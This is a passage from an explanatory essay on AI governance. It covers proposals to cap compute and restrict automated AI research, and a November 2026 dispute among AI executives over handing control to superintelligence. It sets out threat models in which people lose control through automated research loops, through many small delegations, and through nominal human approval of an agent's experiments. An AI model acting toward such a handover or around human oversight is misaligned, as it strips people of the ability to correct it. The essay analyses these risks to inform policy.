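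Aguirre also wants legal limits on the computing power that developers use to train and run any AI, narrow or general, with security features built into the chips to help enforce them. But the software loop that Eth and Davidson describe runs on a fixed supply of chips, so limiting the supply would not necessarily stop it. An appendix to Keep The Future Human partly addresses this by letting an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. If software efficiency doubled every six months, the agency would have to halve the limit twice a year to cancel the gains. With monthly doublings, the limit would have to fall to 1/4,096 of its original level within a year. A limit that started low enough might work better, because it would leave too little computing power for the experiments that research needs.

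Aguirre would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent AI strictly liable for any harm it causes, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. This could discourage reckless projects, but no company could pay for a disaster that affected everybody. He accepts that his plan would delay some medical cures, but argues that people can wait for the benefits of more powerful AI until they know how to build it safely.

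### What a limit on automated research would have to cover

A government could instead limit AI research automation directly. It could hardly do so by banning the ability, because the skills that let an agent repair a hospital database also help it to repair a training program. The rule would have to restrict how companies use their systems, and Chan and colleagues' proposals suggest what it would need to include:

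- **Internal use.** A rule about products would miss systems that a company never sells. Independent experts could test a system before the company puts it to work on research.
- **The whole research process.** Companies would have to report what share of research contributions comes from AI, including contributions from groups of narrow systems.
- **The pace of improvement.** The rule could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, whatever method produces the increase.
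- **Data centres.** Inspectors would need a way to find automated research and pause it without shutting down everything else that runs on the same chips.
- **Other countries.** Rivals would have to be able to verify that everyone was complying, or each would have a reason to cheat.

Permanent inspectors could help with much of this. Chan and colleagues compare them to the American officials who supervise nuclear plants and banks. Inspectors would also have to judge whether human involvement was real. If an agent proposes 500 experiments a day and one person approves them all in an hour, they spend about seven seconds on each.

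Chan and colleagues warn that a government might abuse such powers by slowing research at every company except a favoured one. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports deliberate pacing but doesn't want a handful of companies to control the oversight, according to the Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks regulation isn't enough and calls for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". A moratorium would avoid having to separate permitted research from forbidden research, but it would still need inspectors and international agreement.

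### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should hand over to AI. Early in the month, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". He added that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

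Neither named Anthropic, but Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that they were responding to a view common inside the company. People familiar with its internal discussions said some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

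Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said of AI in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better than democracies, and that the argument against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post, in which he distinguishes AI that runs the world from AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios, which published Mills's report,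 stood by it.

Castro's (2026) *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control but built much the same products as everyone else. His own company could face a similar accusation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying it would probably not be "safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously". It also reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock market listing, told investors that "each new version of a Claude model directly accelerates development of the next". The two statements are compatible, since Claude can speed up research that people still direct, but Amodei didn't say how much of that research Claude could safely do on its own.

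The executives' stated positions on handing control to AI are close. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about turning over governance. Both also want to sell AI that does more and more work by itself. Amodei sensibly distinguishes governing from completing a task, but this doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people could lose control through many separate decisions to delegate tasks. A promise never to hand over control doesn't answer it either, if competition rewards every step towards a handover. Altman seems aware of this. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said that companies would have to take account of competitive pressure and accidental handovers.

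Ball addresses the problem more directly than the executives do. He rejects any future in which people give up their leading role, and argues that a citizen keeps the right to choose a path in life even if a neighbour has better judgement. But he concedes that it is hard to describe how people would stay in charge alongside vastly superhuman machines.

The comparison with self-driving cars works best for decisions that can be reversed and whose results are easy to measure. Crashes are easy to count, and a city that regrets allowing the cars can ban them. People disagree about what counts as good government, so no similar statistic could show that AI governs better. And if officials, soldiers and voters had already lost the means to overrule AI, they could not reverse the decision to let it govern.
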